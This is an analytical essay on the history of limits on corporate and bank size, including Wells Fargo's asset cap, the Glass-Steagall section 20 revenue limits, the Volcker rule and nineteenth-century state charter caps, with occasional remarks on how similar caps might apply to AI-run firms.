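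The Federal Reserve (2020) relented on 8 April, less than a week after lending began, and excluded loans under this programme and a second emergency scheme from the ceiling for as long as the schemes ran. In return, Wells Fargo had to give the benefits from these loans to the Treasury or to approved non-profits that supported small businesses.

This was a much better exception than the one that let JPMorgan buy First Republic, because it met the public need without rewarding the capped firm. It was possible because the regulator could change its own order in a few days. If Congress had written the $1.95 trillion cap into a statute, a café owner who banked with Wells Fargo might have waited much longer.

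### What the cap cost

Wells Fargo's assets barely changed between the end of 2017 and the first quarter of 2025, while every other large American bank in Risk.net's comparison grew by between 18.5 and 141.8 percent. According to Capital Brief, JPMorgan added nearly $2 trillion, about as much as Wells Fargo's total assets, and Bank of America added about $1 trillion. Consumer prices also rose by about 30 percent over the period, so by 2025 the $1.95 trillion cap was worth about $1.5 trillion in 2017 dollars.

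Bloomberg estimated that the cap had cost Wells Fargo roughly $4 billion in profit by August 2020. The estimate assumed that, without the cap, the bank's assets would have grown as fast as its competitors' and earned as much. Wells Fargo had just been through a scandal and might have grown more slowly even without the cap, but the estimate also left out the billions it was spending on reform and the customers it may have lost for good. The $4 billion was about as much as the bank had agreed to pay in its main settlements with prosecutors and other regulators since the cap began.

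A fixed size cap costs a firm most when customer demand is highest, so the cost to Wells Fargo varied. In the second quarter of 2020, when interest rates fell and companies wanted to borrow, the bank's interest income dropped by 18 percent, and its finance chief thought the drop might have been half as large without the cap. More than five years into the restriction, when loan demand was weak, chief executive Charlie Scharf called it "not a material limitation" for the time being, according to Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo CEO Says Fed Asset Cap Will Cause Pain, Eventually*.

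### Where the deposits went

*Size-Based Regulation and Bank Fragility* (Ruan and Vij 2025) is the main economic study of how the cap affected competitors. Siddharth Vij, a finance professor at the University of Georgia, described its results to the *Charlotte Observer* (Muccigrosso 2025, *What's next for Wells Fargo as asset cap penalty ends*). Because of the cap, Wells Fargo lost deposits equal to 2.2 percent of all deposits at American banks. That share would be worth around $430 billion at the 2026 total of about $19.5 trillion. The bank kept household deposits and gave up larger corporate and commercial ones, many of which went to regional banks.

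Ruan and Vij conclude that tighter regulation of large banks helped to make smaller ones fragile before several of them failed in 2023, although anyone who wanted banking to be less concentrated might count the shift in deposits as a success. A plausible explanation is that regional banks took in money that could leave quickly, and some of them were badly prepared for it. Federal insurance covers only $250,000 per depositor at each bank, so a company with $20 million in its account has good reason to withdraw it at the first rumour of trouble, while a family with $8,000 does not.

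The scandal itself may also have driven customers away. Keer Yang of UC Davis found that borrowers in areas more exposed to it became more likely to get their mortgages from online lenders. This makes it harder to tell how much business the bank lost because of the cap. The shift in corporate deposits is better evidence of the cap's effect, since the bank turned some of that money away.

### Why the cap held

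Wells Fargo stayed under the cap for more than seven years, a better compliance record than most limits on corporate size have had. Several features of banking made this possible.

The Federal Reserve had to watch only one firm, which it had supervised for years. Wells Fargo already calculated its assets every day and reported them every quarter on a standard form, so the order needed no new system of measurement. Government examiners already worked inside the bank. Every director had to sign the order, and the bank gave up its right to challenge it in court. The board also had to submit quarterly progress reports, and the Federal Reserve could add further restrictions if progress was poor.

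Wells Fargo also could not easily have started again under another name. A new bank needs a charter and deposit insurance, and regulators would have noticed the same owners applying for them. The owner of an AI-run delivery firm could open a second company without either.

The penalty also grew with time. A bank can pay a fine and move on, but Wells Fargo lost more business each quarter it stayed under the cap, and delaying its reforms added to the losses. Senior people in finance told Bloomberg that they considered the cap the harshest measure regulators had, short of closing a bank. In October 2024, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency also capped TD Bank's American retail business, at $434 billion, over failures to prevent money laundering.

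Arthur Wilmarth, a law professor at George Washington University, thought a one-year cap would have been merely painful, but that the actual cap had begun to look "very draconian" after two and a half years. He has a point about proportion, because nobody in 2018 had chosen a seven-year penalty. The cap's length depended on how slowly the bank reformed and how strict the Federal Reserve decided to be.

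### The release and its critics

The Federal Reserve's board voted unanimously to remove the cap. Its *Order Removing Growth Restriction in Cease and Desist Order Issued Upon Consent* is dated 30 May 2025, and the Federal Reserve (2025) announced the decision on 3 June. The two-page order states that the bank had met the conditions in paragraph 5 and describes the evidence only as "numerous supervisory activities".

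Warren and Waters wrote to the Federal Reserve the next day to demand that it reverse the decision. They wanted it to keep or lower the cap, and preferably to break up the bank, and they asked for five years of its examination reports. They listed three actions against Wells Fargo in the previous nine months. In September 2024 the Comptroller's office found violations in the bank's controls against money laundering. In December the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sued Wells Fargo and two other banks over fraud on the payment service Zelle. In January 2025 the bank's advisory business agreed to pay $35 million for putting clients' cash where it earned them little. Warren and Waters also cited a survey by the Committee for Better Banks, a group set up by a trade union, in which 84 percent of branch workers said they worried about pressure from sales goals.

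Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The Zelle lawsuit was an accusation, and the Bureau had dropped it by March 2025. The survey came from a group that had its own dispute with the bank. Warren and Waters suggested that Donald Trump's election had made the bank careless by making release more likely, but the unanimous vote included governors appointed by Joe Biden. Their complaint about secrecy is much stronger, because examination reports are confidential and outsiders could not check whether Wells Fargo had earned its release.

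The two sides were also applying different tests. Warren and Waters asked whether the bank had stopped breaking the law. Under the order, the bank had to carry out its plans and pass a first review to have the cap lifted, and a bank could do both while still breaking the law elsewhere. The second review, of whether the changes worked, came after the cap was lifted. The Federal Reserve (2026) ended the rest of the order on 5 March 2026.

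By then Wells Fargo was growing quickly. Its assets rose by $82 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and passed $2 trillion for the first time, according to *Wells Fargo assets surpass $2trn as cap lift fuels expansion*. Wells Fargo (2026) put them at about $2.1 trillion in March. In October 2026, *Wells Fargo profit rises on robust loan growth, interest income* (Shetti, 2026) reported that quarterly profit had risen to $5.95 billion from $5.59 billion a year earlier, with growth in credit cards and car loans.

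A cap that is lifted only when a firm proves itself has a great advantage over the state deposit limits that legislatures repealed. Delay works against the firm, because the cap stays until the firm earns its removal. But the review's findings have to stay true after the cap is lifted. Wells Fargo could not replace its managers, systems and habits overnight, so a review in 2025 was a fair guide to how it would behave in 2026. An AI-run firm could switch to a different model the day after passing its review. Any licence that let such a firm grow as its record improved would therefore need a fresh review after any such change.

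### The general cap that the Senate rejected

Congress considered capping the size of every large bank eight years before the Wells Fargo order. In April 2010, Senators Sherrod Brown of Ohio and Ted Kaufman of Delaware introduced the *Safe, Accountable, Fair, and Efficient Banking Act of 2010*, then offered it as an amendment to the bill that became the Dodd-Frank Act.

The amendment had two main limits. The first would have barred any bank from holding more than 10 percent of the country's insured deposits. This went further than the 1994 rule on acquisitions, since a bank already above the limit would have had to shrink. The second would have capped liabilities other than deposits at 2 percent of GDP for a bank and 3 percent for other financial institutions. With GDP at about $15 trillion, a bank could have borrowed up to about $300 billion in the markets. Both limits would have risen with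 the economy, unlike the Wells Fargo ceiling.

The amendment would have forced six banks to shrink: Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Wells Fargo, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. The Senate rejected it on 6 May 2010 by 61 votes to 33. HuffPost (2010) reported that three Republicans voted for it, while Christopher Dodd, the Democrat in charge of the wider bill, voted against it.

Supporters pointed to how fast the largest banks had grown. Americans for Financial Reform's *Summary of the SAFE Banking Act (a.k.a. Brown-Kaufman amendment)* (2010) cited an estimate that the six largest banks' assets had grown from 17 to 63 percent of GDP in 15 years. The group did not want to rely on the regulators who had failed to act before the financial crisis, and a numerical cap in the statute would have left those regulators less discretion. The Nation's *Financial Oligarchy Prevails As 27 Senate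 Dems Join GOP* argued that only breaking up the big banks could guarantee an end to bailouts.

The case against the amendment rests on the claim that size is a poor measure of danger. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Bank Size Not Enough to Measure Its Systemic Risk* compares banks to vehicles: a truck can do more damage than a car, but an alert trucker on an empty road is safer than a distracted driver outside a school. The International Center for Law and Economics' *The Trouble With Bright Lines in Financial Regulation* makes a similar argument about size thresholds in general, citing the bank failures of 2023. Silicon Valley Bank, the largest of its examples, had about $200 billion in assets, mostly funded by deposits, so it would have been within the Brown-Kaufman limits. Ratnovski, in *Bank Size and Systemic Risk*, accepts that large banks do more harm when they fail, partly because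 small banks cannot easily take over their work. The paper's proposed remedies include requiring large banks to hold more capital and making them simpler.

These are good arguments about financial stability, where size is a proxy for the risk of a disastrous failure. They have less force against a cap on AI-run firms, where the concern is the accumulation of resources itself. An AI-run firm that controlled a tenth of the country's warehouses would be worrying even if it were solvent.

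Six powerful firms also stood to lose from the amendment immediately. The Wells Fargo order avoided that problem by capping the bank at its existing size, so the bank did not have to sell anything. A general cap on AI-run firms could avoid it too, if lawmakers set the cap while every such firm is still far below it.

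## How did the Glass-Steagall separation of banking come undone?

The Banking Act of 1933, the best-known American example of structural separation, kept ordinary banks out of most securities business but put no limit on how large a bank or securities firm could grow. Congress repealed its main provisions in 1999. By then the Federal Reserve had spent 12 years letting banks back into the securities business, mostly by reinterpreting two words in the Act, and Citicorp had already merged with the owner of one of Wall Street's largest investment banks.

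### What the four sections forbade

A commercial bank takes deposits and makes loans. An investment bank helps companies and governments raise money by selling securities, mainly shares and bonds. It often underwrites the sale, meaning it buys the whole issue and then looks for investors. If too few investors want the securities, the investment bank has to keep them or sell them at a loss.

Lawyers use the name Glass-Steagall for four sections of the 1933 Act, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Glass-Steagall Act* explains. Section 16 applies to the bank itself, which may buy and sell securities when customers ask it to but may not underwrite them or trade in them for its own account. Congress exempted federal government bonds and the general bonds of states and cities, which it considered safe. These are permitted securities, and most others, including company shares and corporate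 bonds, are restricted.

Section 21 applies the same separation to securities firms, which may not take deposits. Section 20 barred member banks of the Federal Reserve System from being affiliated, through common ownership, with a firm "engaged principally" in underwriting or selling securities. Section 32 barred anyone from being a director, officer or employee of both a member bank and a firm "primarily engaged" in securities at the same time.

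The word "principally" caused most of the later trouble, and at least one senator saw the danger in 1933. According to *Securities Industry Association v. Board of Governors of Federal Reserve System* (1988), a ruling by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, a draft of section 21 applied only to firms engaged "principally" in securities. Senator Robert Bulkley had the word removed from that section because the great investment houses did so many kinds of business that one could doubt whether investment was the principal one, but Congress left it in section 20. Senator Carter Glass wanted to abolish banks' securities affiliates altogether, but the Senate thought this impossible and settled for separating them from banks "as far as possible".

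### The conflicts of interest

Banks had set up many of these affiliates during the First World War to sell government bonds. In the 1920s the affiliates moved into corporate shares and bonds, which the banks themselves could not properly sell. Between 1927 and 1930 commercial banks more than doubled their share of new bond issues.

After the crash of 1929, a Senate investigation led by the lawyer Ferdinand Pecora found that banks had used their affiliates to speculate in the banks' own shares and to manipulate prices. When depositors asked for impartial advice, some banks sent them to the affiliate, which sold them securities it wanted to get rid of. Bank officers also collected large payments from the affiliates' deals.

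Suppose a bank's affiliate has underwritten $20 million of railway bonds and can sell only half of them. The bank could recommend the rest to its depositors, lend depositors the money to buy them, or put them in trust accounts it manages. It could also lend to the railway so that the bonds kept paying interest for a while. Each step would help the affiliate at the expense of the bank or its customers, and an outsider would have trouble distinguishing it from ordinary business. The Supreme Court later called such dangers "subtle hazards". Separation removes the motive, so an inspector does not have to judge whether each loan or piece of advice was honest.

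### How firms complied

J.P. Morgan & Co., which had done both kinds of business, split in two. J.P. Morgan Jr. kept the commercial bank, while other partners and employees left to form a securities firm, Morgan Stanley, with its own directors and managers.

Most large banks had less to do to comply with the Act, because the major securities affiliates had already closed by the time it passed. The Depression and the Senate hearings had ruined their business and reputation. This made the separation much easier to introduce, since Congress was mainly preventing banks from reopening businesses they had given up. Two years later, Glass himself supported an amendment that would have let banks underwrite securities again, but it did not become law.

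The Act also let the two halves of the old Morgan firm serve the same customers. The commercial bank could lend to a steel company while Morgan Stanley sold the company's bonds. The Congressional Research Service points out that nothing in the four sections limited how large either firm could grow.

### Why banks wanted to return

For several decades the separation caused few disputes. Then inflation rose in the 1960s and 1970s, while federal law still capped the interest banks could pay on deposits. Savers moved their money to securities firms' money market funds, which worked much like bank accounts. Large companies began to borrow by selling commercial paper, a form of short-term debt, directly to investors. Bank loans fell from about 22 percent of the liabilities of non-financial companies in 1974 to 13.7 percent at the end of 1994, according to *H.R. 1062, "The Financial Services Competitiveness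 Act of 1995" and Related Issues* (Helfer, 1995). Ricki Helfer, who chaired the FDIC, told Congress that Glass-Steagall was like a dam in a river that was finding other channels.

Banks asked their regulators for permission to follow their customers into the securities markets. In 1971 the Supreme Court struck down a rule by the Comptroller of the Currency that let banks run pooled investment funds. The Comptroller had not explained how the funds complied with the Glass-Steagall Act, but the Court said that judges should give great weight to a regulator's reasonable reading of the law. So the Comptroller and the Federal Reserve began to write long legal justifications for their approvals, and the courts upheld most of them.

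The Comptroller also gradually widened section 16 in this way. His office let banks broker shares, advise investment companies and trade contracts tied to the price of shares that the banks could not freely buy. In 1995 the Supreme Court confirmed that the "business of banking" could include activities the statute did not list, although it doubted that a bank could run a general travel agency.

### From 5 percent to 25

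The larger change came through section 20. In early 1987 Bankers Trust wanted an affiliate to place commercial paper with investors, so the Federal Reserve had to decide what "engaged principally" meant. The bank argued that a firm's principal activity was its largest one, which would have allowed almost half of an affiliate's business to be in restricted securities. The Federal Reserve chose a stricter meaning that covered any "substantial" activity. It measured activity by gross revenue and found that a share below 5 percent did not count as substantial.

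On 30 April 1987 the Federal Reserve Board approved applications from Citicorp, J.P. Morgan and Bankers Trust by three votes to two. Paul Volcker, then chairman, dissented. The affiliates, soon known as section 20 subsidiaries, could underwrite commercial paper, some municipal bonds and mortgage-backed securities. Each could earn no more than 5 percent of its revenue from restricted securities, averaged over two years, and could hold no more than 5 percent of the national market in any one type of restricted security.

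Both sides went to court. The Securities Industry Association, which represented the investment banks, argued that section 20 covered government bonds too, so a subsidiary formed to deal in securities of any kind was engaged principally in them. The banks argued that the 5 percent limit was too low. Congress froze new approvals until March 1988.

The Second Circuit ruled that February, and the Supreme Court later declined to hear the case. The Second Circuit agreed with the Federal Reserve that government bonds did not count as "securities" under section 20, since it would be odd to forbid an affiliate to do what the bank could do itself. It also accepted a revenue limit of 5 to 10 percent. The judges observed that a looser reading would let a bank join with a firm like Merrill Lynch, which Congress could not have intended, though Bank of America agreed to buy Merrill twenty years later.

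But the court struck down the market-share limit. It said that Congress had been worried in 1933 about banks risking their solvency, and that an affiliate's share of the national market was unrelated to that concern. That limit was the only part of the order that resembled a size cap. Without it, a section 20 subsidiary could become one of the country's largest underwriters if its permitted business was large enough. A law meant to limit economic power would need to state that aim, or a court might strike down its limits for the same reason.

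In January 1989 the Federal Reserve let five banking groups underwrite corporate bonds of every kind and, after a delay, shares. That September it raised the revenue limit to 10 percent. In 1993 it added an alternative formula to correct for changes in interest rates, but by late 1996 only five subsidiaries were using it because the necessary accounting systems were expensive. From November 1996, interest on the kinds of bond that a bank could hold as an investment counted as permitted revenue, so some income stopped counting toward the limit even though the business had not changed.

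The final increase, to 25 percent, came on 20 December 1996 and took effect the following March. The Federal Reserve Board's *Revenue Limit on Bank-Ineligible Activities of Subsidiaries of Bank Holding Companies* (1996) explains that corporate bonds and shares earned higher fees than the securities approved in 1987, so the same amount of work now used up more of the limit. Competition had also cut subsidiaries' commissions from ordinary broking, which was permitted business. After nine years of supervision, the Federal Reserve had concluded that a subsidiary near the old 10 percent limit was far from being principally a securities underwriter.

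Opponents replied that a quarter of a firm's revenue was obviously substantial. The Federal Reserve answered that an activity was not necessarily substantial if three quarters of the business lay elsewhere. This answer is the weakest part of the order, because a restaurant that earned a quarter of its revenue from wine would surely call wine a substantial part of its trade. The points about fees and commissions are better, and no opponent disputed them, but they justify a smaller change to the limit much better than they justify multiplying it by two and a half.

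Still, the Federal Reserve refused requests to raise the limit to 50 percent and acknowledged that it could not abolish the limit, however safe the business proved to be. It also had to respect a 1947 precedent on section 32, in which the Supreme Court had treated underwriting as substantial when it brought in between 26 and 40 percent of a firm's revenue. The new limit was just below that range.

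Judges today might not allow so much reinterpretation. In 2024 the Supreme Court told lower courts to decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means, without deferring to the agency that enforces it. That would make it harder for a regulator to loosen or tighten a law on AI-run firms by reinterpreting it. If the law applied to firms "principally" managed by AI agents, someone would still have to decide whether "principally" meant most of the decisions, the most valuable ones, or a quarter of the payroll.

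### How to stretch a ratio

A firm can raise the amount allowed under a limit set as a share of revenue by adding revenue of the permitted kind, which it can't do when the limit is a fixed amount. Suppose a subsidiary earns $90 million a year from government bonds and $10 million from corporate bonds, the most that a 10 percent limit allows. If its parent moves in another business that earns $100 million from government bonds, total revenue rises to $200 million, and the subsidiary can now earn $20 million from corporate bonds even though the regulator has changed nothing.

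The true allowance is slightly higher, because restricted revenue also adds to the total. If *P* is permitted revenue and *r* is the limit written as a fraction, then

maximum restricted revenue = *r* × *P* / (1 − *r*)

| Limit | Allowance with $90 million of permitted revenue | Allowance with $190 million of permitted revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | $4.7 million | $10.0 million |
| 10 percent | $10.0 million | $21.1 million |
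| 25 percent | $30.0 million | $63.3 million |

Raising the limit from 10 to 25 percent triples the allowance for a subsidiary whose permitted business stays the same. For a subsidiary that also brought in the extra government-bond business, the allowance could grow more than 13-fold, from $4.7 million to $63.3 million, while the limit itself rose only fivefold, from 5 to 25 percent.

Most banks had set up their section 20 subsidiaries by transferring permitted securities business out of the bank or its sister companies, according to *Activities of Securities Subsidiaries of Bank Holding Companies* (Fogel, 1990). Richard Fogel, an official at the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, testified that they did this to create enough revenue to make the restricted business worthwhile. GAO's *Bank Powers* adds that some banks might have to deal heavily in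 government bonds that had little to do with their strategy. Regional banks complained that they had too little permitted business to move. Security Pacific, a large Californian bank, had raised a similar objection in the 1988 case, saying that its New York rivals would get bigger allowances because they did more permitted business.

The early subsidiaries did not use all the capacity they had created for restricted underwriting under the revenue limit. In the third quarter of 1989 the 13 active ones underwrote about $69 billion of restricted securities, but nearly all of it was commercial paper, which earns low fees, and this underwriting produced less than 2 percent of their revenue. By the mid-1990s the limit had begun to matter. Kwan (1997) found in *Cracking the Glass-Steagall Barriers* that the busiest subsidiaries were close to the 10 percent limit, and that two of the ten largest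 underwriters of American corporate debt in the first half of 1996 belonged to banking groups.

When a group moved government-bond dealing to its securities subsidiary, the bank that held the insured deposits lost a fairly safe source of profit. This made the bank smaller and less diversified, even though the 1933 Act was supposed to protect it.

The Federal Reserve had anticipated some manipulation. It refused to let a group add together the revenues of several affiliates, and it rejected a test based on sales volume because a dealer could inflate its sales by trading the same government bonds back and forth. An AI-run firm could easily do something similar. If a law allowed it to earn no more than 10 percent of its revenue from lending, for example, its agents could inflate its total revenue by repeatedly selling computing time to a sister company and buying it back. The regulator would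 have to exclude sales within the group, and would need a good test of control to determine which companies belonged to the group.

### The firewalls come down

The Federal Reserve also imposed what it called firewalls between each bank and its section 20 subsidiary. The bank could not lend customers money to buy securities the subsidiary was underwriting. The two could not share directors or market each other's services. These conduct rules were meant to prevent the old abuses now that common ownership had returned. Bankers told GAO that the firewalls were "overkill" because other laws already covered conflicts of interest.

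In October 1996 the Federal Reserve ended the ban on joint marketing by a bank and its securities affiliate and let them share directors, within limits. In January 1997 it proposed to drop most of the remaining firewalls between them. By then the Comptroller of the Currency was preparing to let banks enter new businesses through their own subsidiaries, which threatened to make the Federal Reserve's system of separate affiliates unnecessary.

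Senators complained about this at a hearing recorded in the Senate Banking Committee's *The Federal Reserve's Proposed Changes in Section 20 Firewalls* (1997). Alfonse D'Amato, the committee's chairman, saw "an unhealthy competition between regulators", each of which wanted to supervise the new business. He admitted that Congress shared the blame because it had failed to pass a broader reform. Lauch Faircloth, who led the hearing, agreed, but he also supported the 25 percent limit, one of the main results of the process he objected to. It is therefore hard to blame the agencies alone for eroding the law.

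### Citicorp, Travelers and the repeal

Under the 10 percent limit, a bank had to build a securities business almost from nothing, because most established firms earned too much from restricted securities for a bank to buy them. Kwan expected the 25 percent limit to make buying an established firm more practical. Bankers Trust agreed to buy the investment bank Alex. Brown in April 1997, a month after the new limit took effect, and other banks soon made similar purchases.

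In April 1998 Citicorp, one of the country's largest banks, announced a merger with Travelers, an insurance group that also owned the investment bank Salomon Smith Barney. The Federal Reserve let the new company, Citigroup, keep Salomon Smith Barney as a section 20 subsidiary under the 25 percent limit. Less than two years earlier, the Federal Reserve had reviewed the accounts of the largest investment banks and said it was "not apparent" that they would comply with that limit. People often describe the merger as a violation of Glass-Steagall that Congress later excused, but that is too simple because the Federal Reserve had allowed this arrangement under the existing rules.

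Insurance was the main legal problem, because a separate 1956 law barred bank holding companies from most insurance underwriting. But that law gave a new bank holding company two years to sell prohibited businesses, and the Federal Reserve could extend the deadline to five. Citigroup could therefore complete the merger in October 1998 and wait for Congress to change the law. If Congress had refused, Citigroup would have had to sell a large part of the merged company.

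In November 1999, Congress passed the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which repealed sections 20 and 32, so a single holding company could own a bank, a securities firm and an insurer, and the same people could run them. Sections 16 and 21 remain in force, so a bank still may not underwrite corporate shares itself, and a securities firm still may not take deposits. Other laws still limit how much a bank may lend to its sister companies. The Federal Reserve Board's *About Securities Underwriting and Dealing Subsidiaries* still describes a 25 percent revenue limit for groups that use the old kind of subsidiary, even though section 20, which the limit interpreted, has been repealed.

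The higher limit probably helped the repeal, although the Securities Industry Association had warned in 1996 that it would remove the banks' reason to support new legislation. Banks could now buy investment banks, while an investment bank still could not freely buy a bank, so the securities industry had its own reason to want the law changed.

### Was the separation justified in the first place?

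In a footnote to its 1996 order, the Federal Reserve cited research suggesting that Congress had misread the evidence in 1933. Randall Kroszner and Raghuram Rajan had compared securities that bank affiliates underwrote between 1921 and 1929 with similar ones from independent investment banks. They found that the affiliates' issues were of higher quality and performed better, when they should have done worse if affiliates had used their banks' good name to sell bad securities to the public. James Ang and Terry Richardson, who studied bonds issued between 1926 and 1934, also found lower default rates among those from bank affiliates.

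In *The Glass–Steagall Act*, published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, Michel (2016) reports that 26.3 percent of all national banks failed from 1930 to 1933, compared with 6.5 percent of the 62 that had securities affiliates in 1929 and 7.6 percent of 145 banks with large bond operations. Michel also cites a Federal Reserve study of 105 banks that suspended business in 1931. Losses on bonds were the primary cause in six cases and an important contributing cause in four more, while most of the trouble came from careless or dishonest lending.

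The failure rates are less convincing than they look because banks with securities affiliates were mostly large city banks. Many of the others were small and depended on local farmers, so they were likely to fail more often with or without Glass-Steagall. Kroszner and Rajan's study is much better evidence because it compares similar securities. It suggests that investors knew about the conflict of interest and that banks protected their reputations by choosing safer issues to sell. But it mainly tests whether affiliates sold bad securities to the public. A bank could sell good bonds and still weaken itself by lending to a struggling affiliate, or give a particular depositor bad advice.

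American bank runs became rare after 1933, which supporters of the separation can cite in its favor, but the same Act created federal deposit insurance, a more obvious reason for depositors to stay calm. Canada, which by 2008 let its banks own securities firms, had a milder crisis than the United States. The Congressional Research Service considers the international evidence inconclusive because countries with very different banking rules had panics in the 1990s.

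### The argument about 2008

The worst financial crisis since the 1930s began less than a decade after the repeal. Those who blame the repeal say it let groups with insured deposits take on far more risk and become too large to fail. The economist Joseph Stiglitz argued it also brought the risk-taking culture of investment banks into commercial banking. Their best example is Citigroup, which lost tens of billions of dollars, much of it on mortgage-backed securities, and needed $45 billion of government capital.

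Defenders of the repeal reply that most of the firms at the centre of the crisis would have been legal under the old law. Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers were investment banks without a large commercial bank. Washington Mutual and Countrywide got into trouble by making bad home loans, and AIG was an insurer. Even at its strictest, the old law let a bank make a mortgage and sell it to an unaffiliated firm, which could turn it into a security. The repeal also made the crisis easier to handle, since JPMorgan could buy Bear Stearns and Bank of America could buy Merrill Lynch without first finding a way around section 20.

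The second side has the better case about the repeal itself. Large banks could already own securities firms by 1997, so the 1999 vote changed less than its fame suggests. The combined effect of all the loosening since 1987 is harder to dismiss. If the original separation had held, Citigroup could not have existed in the form it did, and a failure there would have threatened fewer businesses at once. But house prices would still have risen and fallen, and lenders would still have made bad mortgages. The 2008 mergers that some call useful also left the largest banks larger.

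### The Volcker rule

After the crisis, Congress adopted a narrower ban in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 instead of restoring sections 20 and 32. Former Federal Reserve chairman Paul Volcker had proposed the ban after leaving office. The Volcker rule bars a banking group, including the bank's sister companies, from trading in securities for its own short-term profit and from owning or sponsoring hedge funds or private equity funds, with some exceptions. The group may still underwrite securities, trade to serve its customers, reduce its own risks and deal in government bonds.

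These exceptions make the rule difficult to enforce because they depend on the purpose of a trade, whereas examiners could check compliance with Section 20 against a number. Suppose a bank buys $50 million of a company's bonds on Monday and sells them at a profit on Thursday. It may have been holding the bonds to sell to customers, or betting that the price would rise. The records could look the same in both cases.

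Five agencies took until December 2013 to agree on detailed regulations. Under these, a position held for less than 60 days counted as a bet on prices unless the bank could show otherwise. In 2018 Congress exempted most banks with assets of $10 billion or less. The agencies dropped the 60-day presumption in 2019, and in 2020 they allowed banks to invest in more kinds of fund, including venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young companies.

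The central ban on short-term trading remains in force, but regulators are still expanding what else banks may do. On 2 December 2026 the Comptroller's office confirmed that national banks may invest in venture capital funds they do not control, according to Newsroom America. It set conditions for this in an interpretive letter and withdrew its more cautious 2021 guidance. As with the section 20 limits, the change did not need a vote in Congress.

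## Why did state limits on corporate size fail to stop Standard Oil, and what did the 1911 break-up change?

For most of the nineteenth century, American states capped the capital of ordinary business corporations and usually barred one corporation from owning shares in another. These limits are the nearest precedent for a general cap on AI-run firms, because they applied to manufacturers, miners and shipping lines that had done nothing wrong. Standard Oil came to dominate the American oil industry while many of these limits were still in force, because each limit bound one corporation chartered by one state, and Standard Oil combined dozens of corporations from many states. The Supreme Court ordered its break-up in 1911, but the same shareholders received shares in all the separated companies, which were slow to compete with one another.

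### Ceilings in the charter

Justice Louis Brandeis, a longtime critic of big business, wrote one of the best short histories of state limits on corporate size in his dissent in *Liggett v. Lee* (1933). Florida had begun to charge chain-store owners a higher licence fee per shop than independent shopkeepers paid, and thirteen corporations sued. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down part of the law. In his dissent, Brandeis traced how the states had first limited the size of corporations and then given up.

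The government charter that created a corporation stated its authorised capital, meaning the total face value of the shares it could issue. State law capped this amount. New York's 1811 law for manufacturers set the cap at $100,000. Most states raised their caps several times before abolishing them.

| State | Last general limit | Year abolished |
|---|---|---|
| New York | $5 million | 1890 |
| Massachusetts (manufacturers) | $1 million | 1899 |
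| Maine | $10 million | 1901 |
| Pennsylvania | $1 million, or $5 million for iron and steel | 1905 |
| New Hampshire | $5 million | 1919 |
| Michigan | $50 million | 1921 |
| Missouri | $50 million | 1927 |

Limits also varied by trade, apparently because legislators tried to match them to what an efficient business needed. In 1870 Massachusetts limited companies that bred herring to $5,000 of capital. New York raised its limit for ocean shipping lines from $2 million in 1852 to $20 million in 1867, then cut it to $4 million in 1875. Until 1918 Maryland limited mining companies to $3 million of capital and, in most of the state, to 500 acres of land. A cap on an AI-run firm's computing power would resemble Maryland's limit on land, since it would restrict the resource itself as well as the money that buys it.

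Charters also listed the kinds of business a corporation could do, and many expired after 20, 30 or 50 years. States limited how much a corporation could borrow. A corporation could not own shares in another unless a state expressly allowed it, so, in Brandeis's words, "the holding company was impossible".

Officials could check a corporation's authorised capital by reading its charter, but it was a poor measure of size, because a corporation that reinvested its profits could grow for decades without issuing another share. The decree that later broke up the oil group, *U.S. v. Standard Oil Co. of New Jersey* (U.S. Circuit Court for the Eastern District of Missouri, 1911), put Standard Oil of Indiana's share capital at only $1 million, although the company ran a giant refinery at Whiting, near Chicago. Even a state that strictly enforced its limit would have done little to restrain growth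 funded by reinvested profits.

### New Jersey sells charters

Brandeis thought the states dropped their limits on corporate size because the limits had become futile, not because legislators had stopped believing in them. A business that found New York's law too strict could incorporate in New Jersey and keep operating in New York. New Jersey collected a filing fee and an annual tax. States commonly based these charges on the amount of a corporation's stock, so they earned more from large corporations than from small ones.

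In 1888 New Jersey became the first state to give corporations a general power to own shares in other corporations, and it removed the remaining conditions in 1893. New York abolished its cap on capital in 1890 after losing incorporations to New Jersey. Two years later its governor approved a special charter for General Electric, modelled on New Jersey's law, because the company would otherwise have incorporated there. New York then let all corporations own shares in one another, but New Jersey's law was still more attractive. In the first seven months of 1899, founders set up 1,336 corporations in New Jersey, with more than $2 billion of authorised capital in total. By 1904 the country's seven largest trusts, or big industrial combinations, all had New Jersey charters.

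Maine, Delaware and West Virginia competed for the same business, and officials and private agencies printed pamphlets to advertise the states' laws. "The race was one not of diligence, but of laxity," Brandeis wrote. But Arizona and South Dakota charged so little that they attracted dubious companies, investors became wary of their charters, and respectable founders stayed away.

In 1911 Woodrow Wilson, then governor of New Jersey, called for stricter rules. Two years later the legislature passed laws known as the Seven Sisters, which again barred corporations from owning shares in one another. Companies went elsewhere and the state's revenue fell. The state repealed the laws in 1917, on the advice of a commission that said they had brought "no gain to the people of the country".

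Brandeis's explanation fits New York and New Jersey better than Michigan, which raised its limit to $50 million in 1917 and kept that limit for another four years. States had also been raising their limits long before 1888, presumably because factories and ships had become more expensive. Bittlingmayer (1996) also points to a federal cause. National competition law treated cartels, in which separate firms agree on prices, more harshly than merged firms, especially until 1904. This gave rivals who had been fixing prices a reason to merge, and New Jersey offered them a convenient way to do so.

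An AI-run firm could move its charter even more easily, since it may have few staff and no factory, and Argentina already hopes to attract such firms. Florida's chain-store law avoided this problem by applying to every chain with shops in Florida, even one incorporated in Delaware. Instead of setting a ceiling, it charged a fee that rose as a chain grew. As passed, the state fee was $5 a year for an independent shopkeeper and averaged $33.65 per shop for a company with 100 shops in several counties. A country could likewise apply a cap or a rising charge to any AI-run firm that sold to its residents, but it would have trouble collecting from a firm with no property there.

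### Nine trustees and forty companies

John D. Rockefeller and his partners founded the Standard Oil Company of Ohio in 1870 and began buying other refiners. By 1880 it had at least 80 percent of American refining capacity, according to Scherer (2011), in *Standard Oil as a Technological Innovator*. It held some of these businesses in its own name, some in the names of affiliated firms and some in the names of their former owners.

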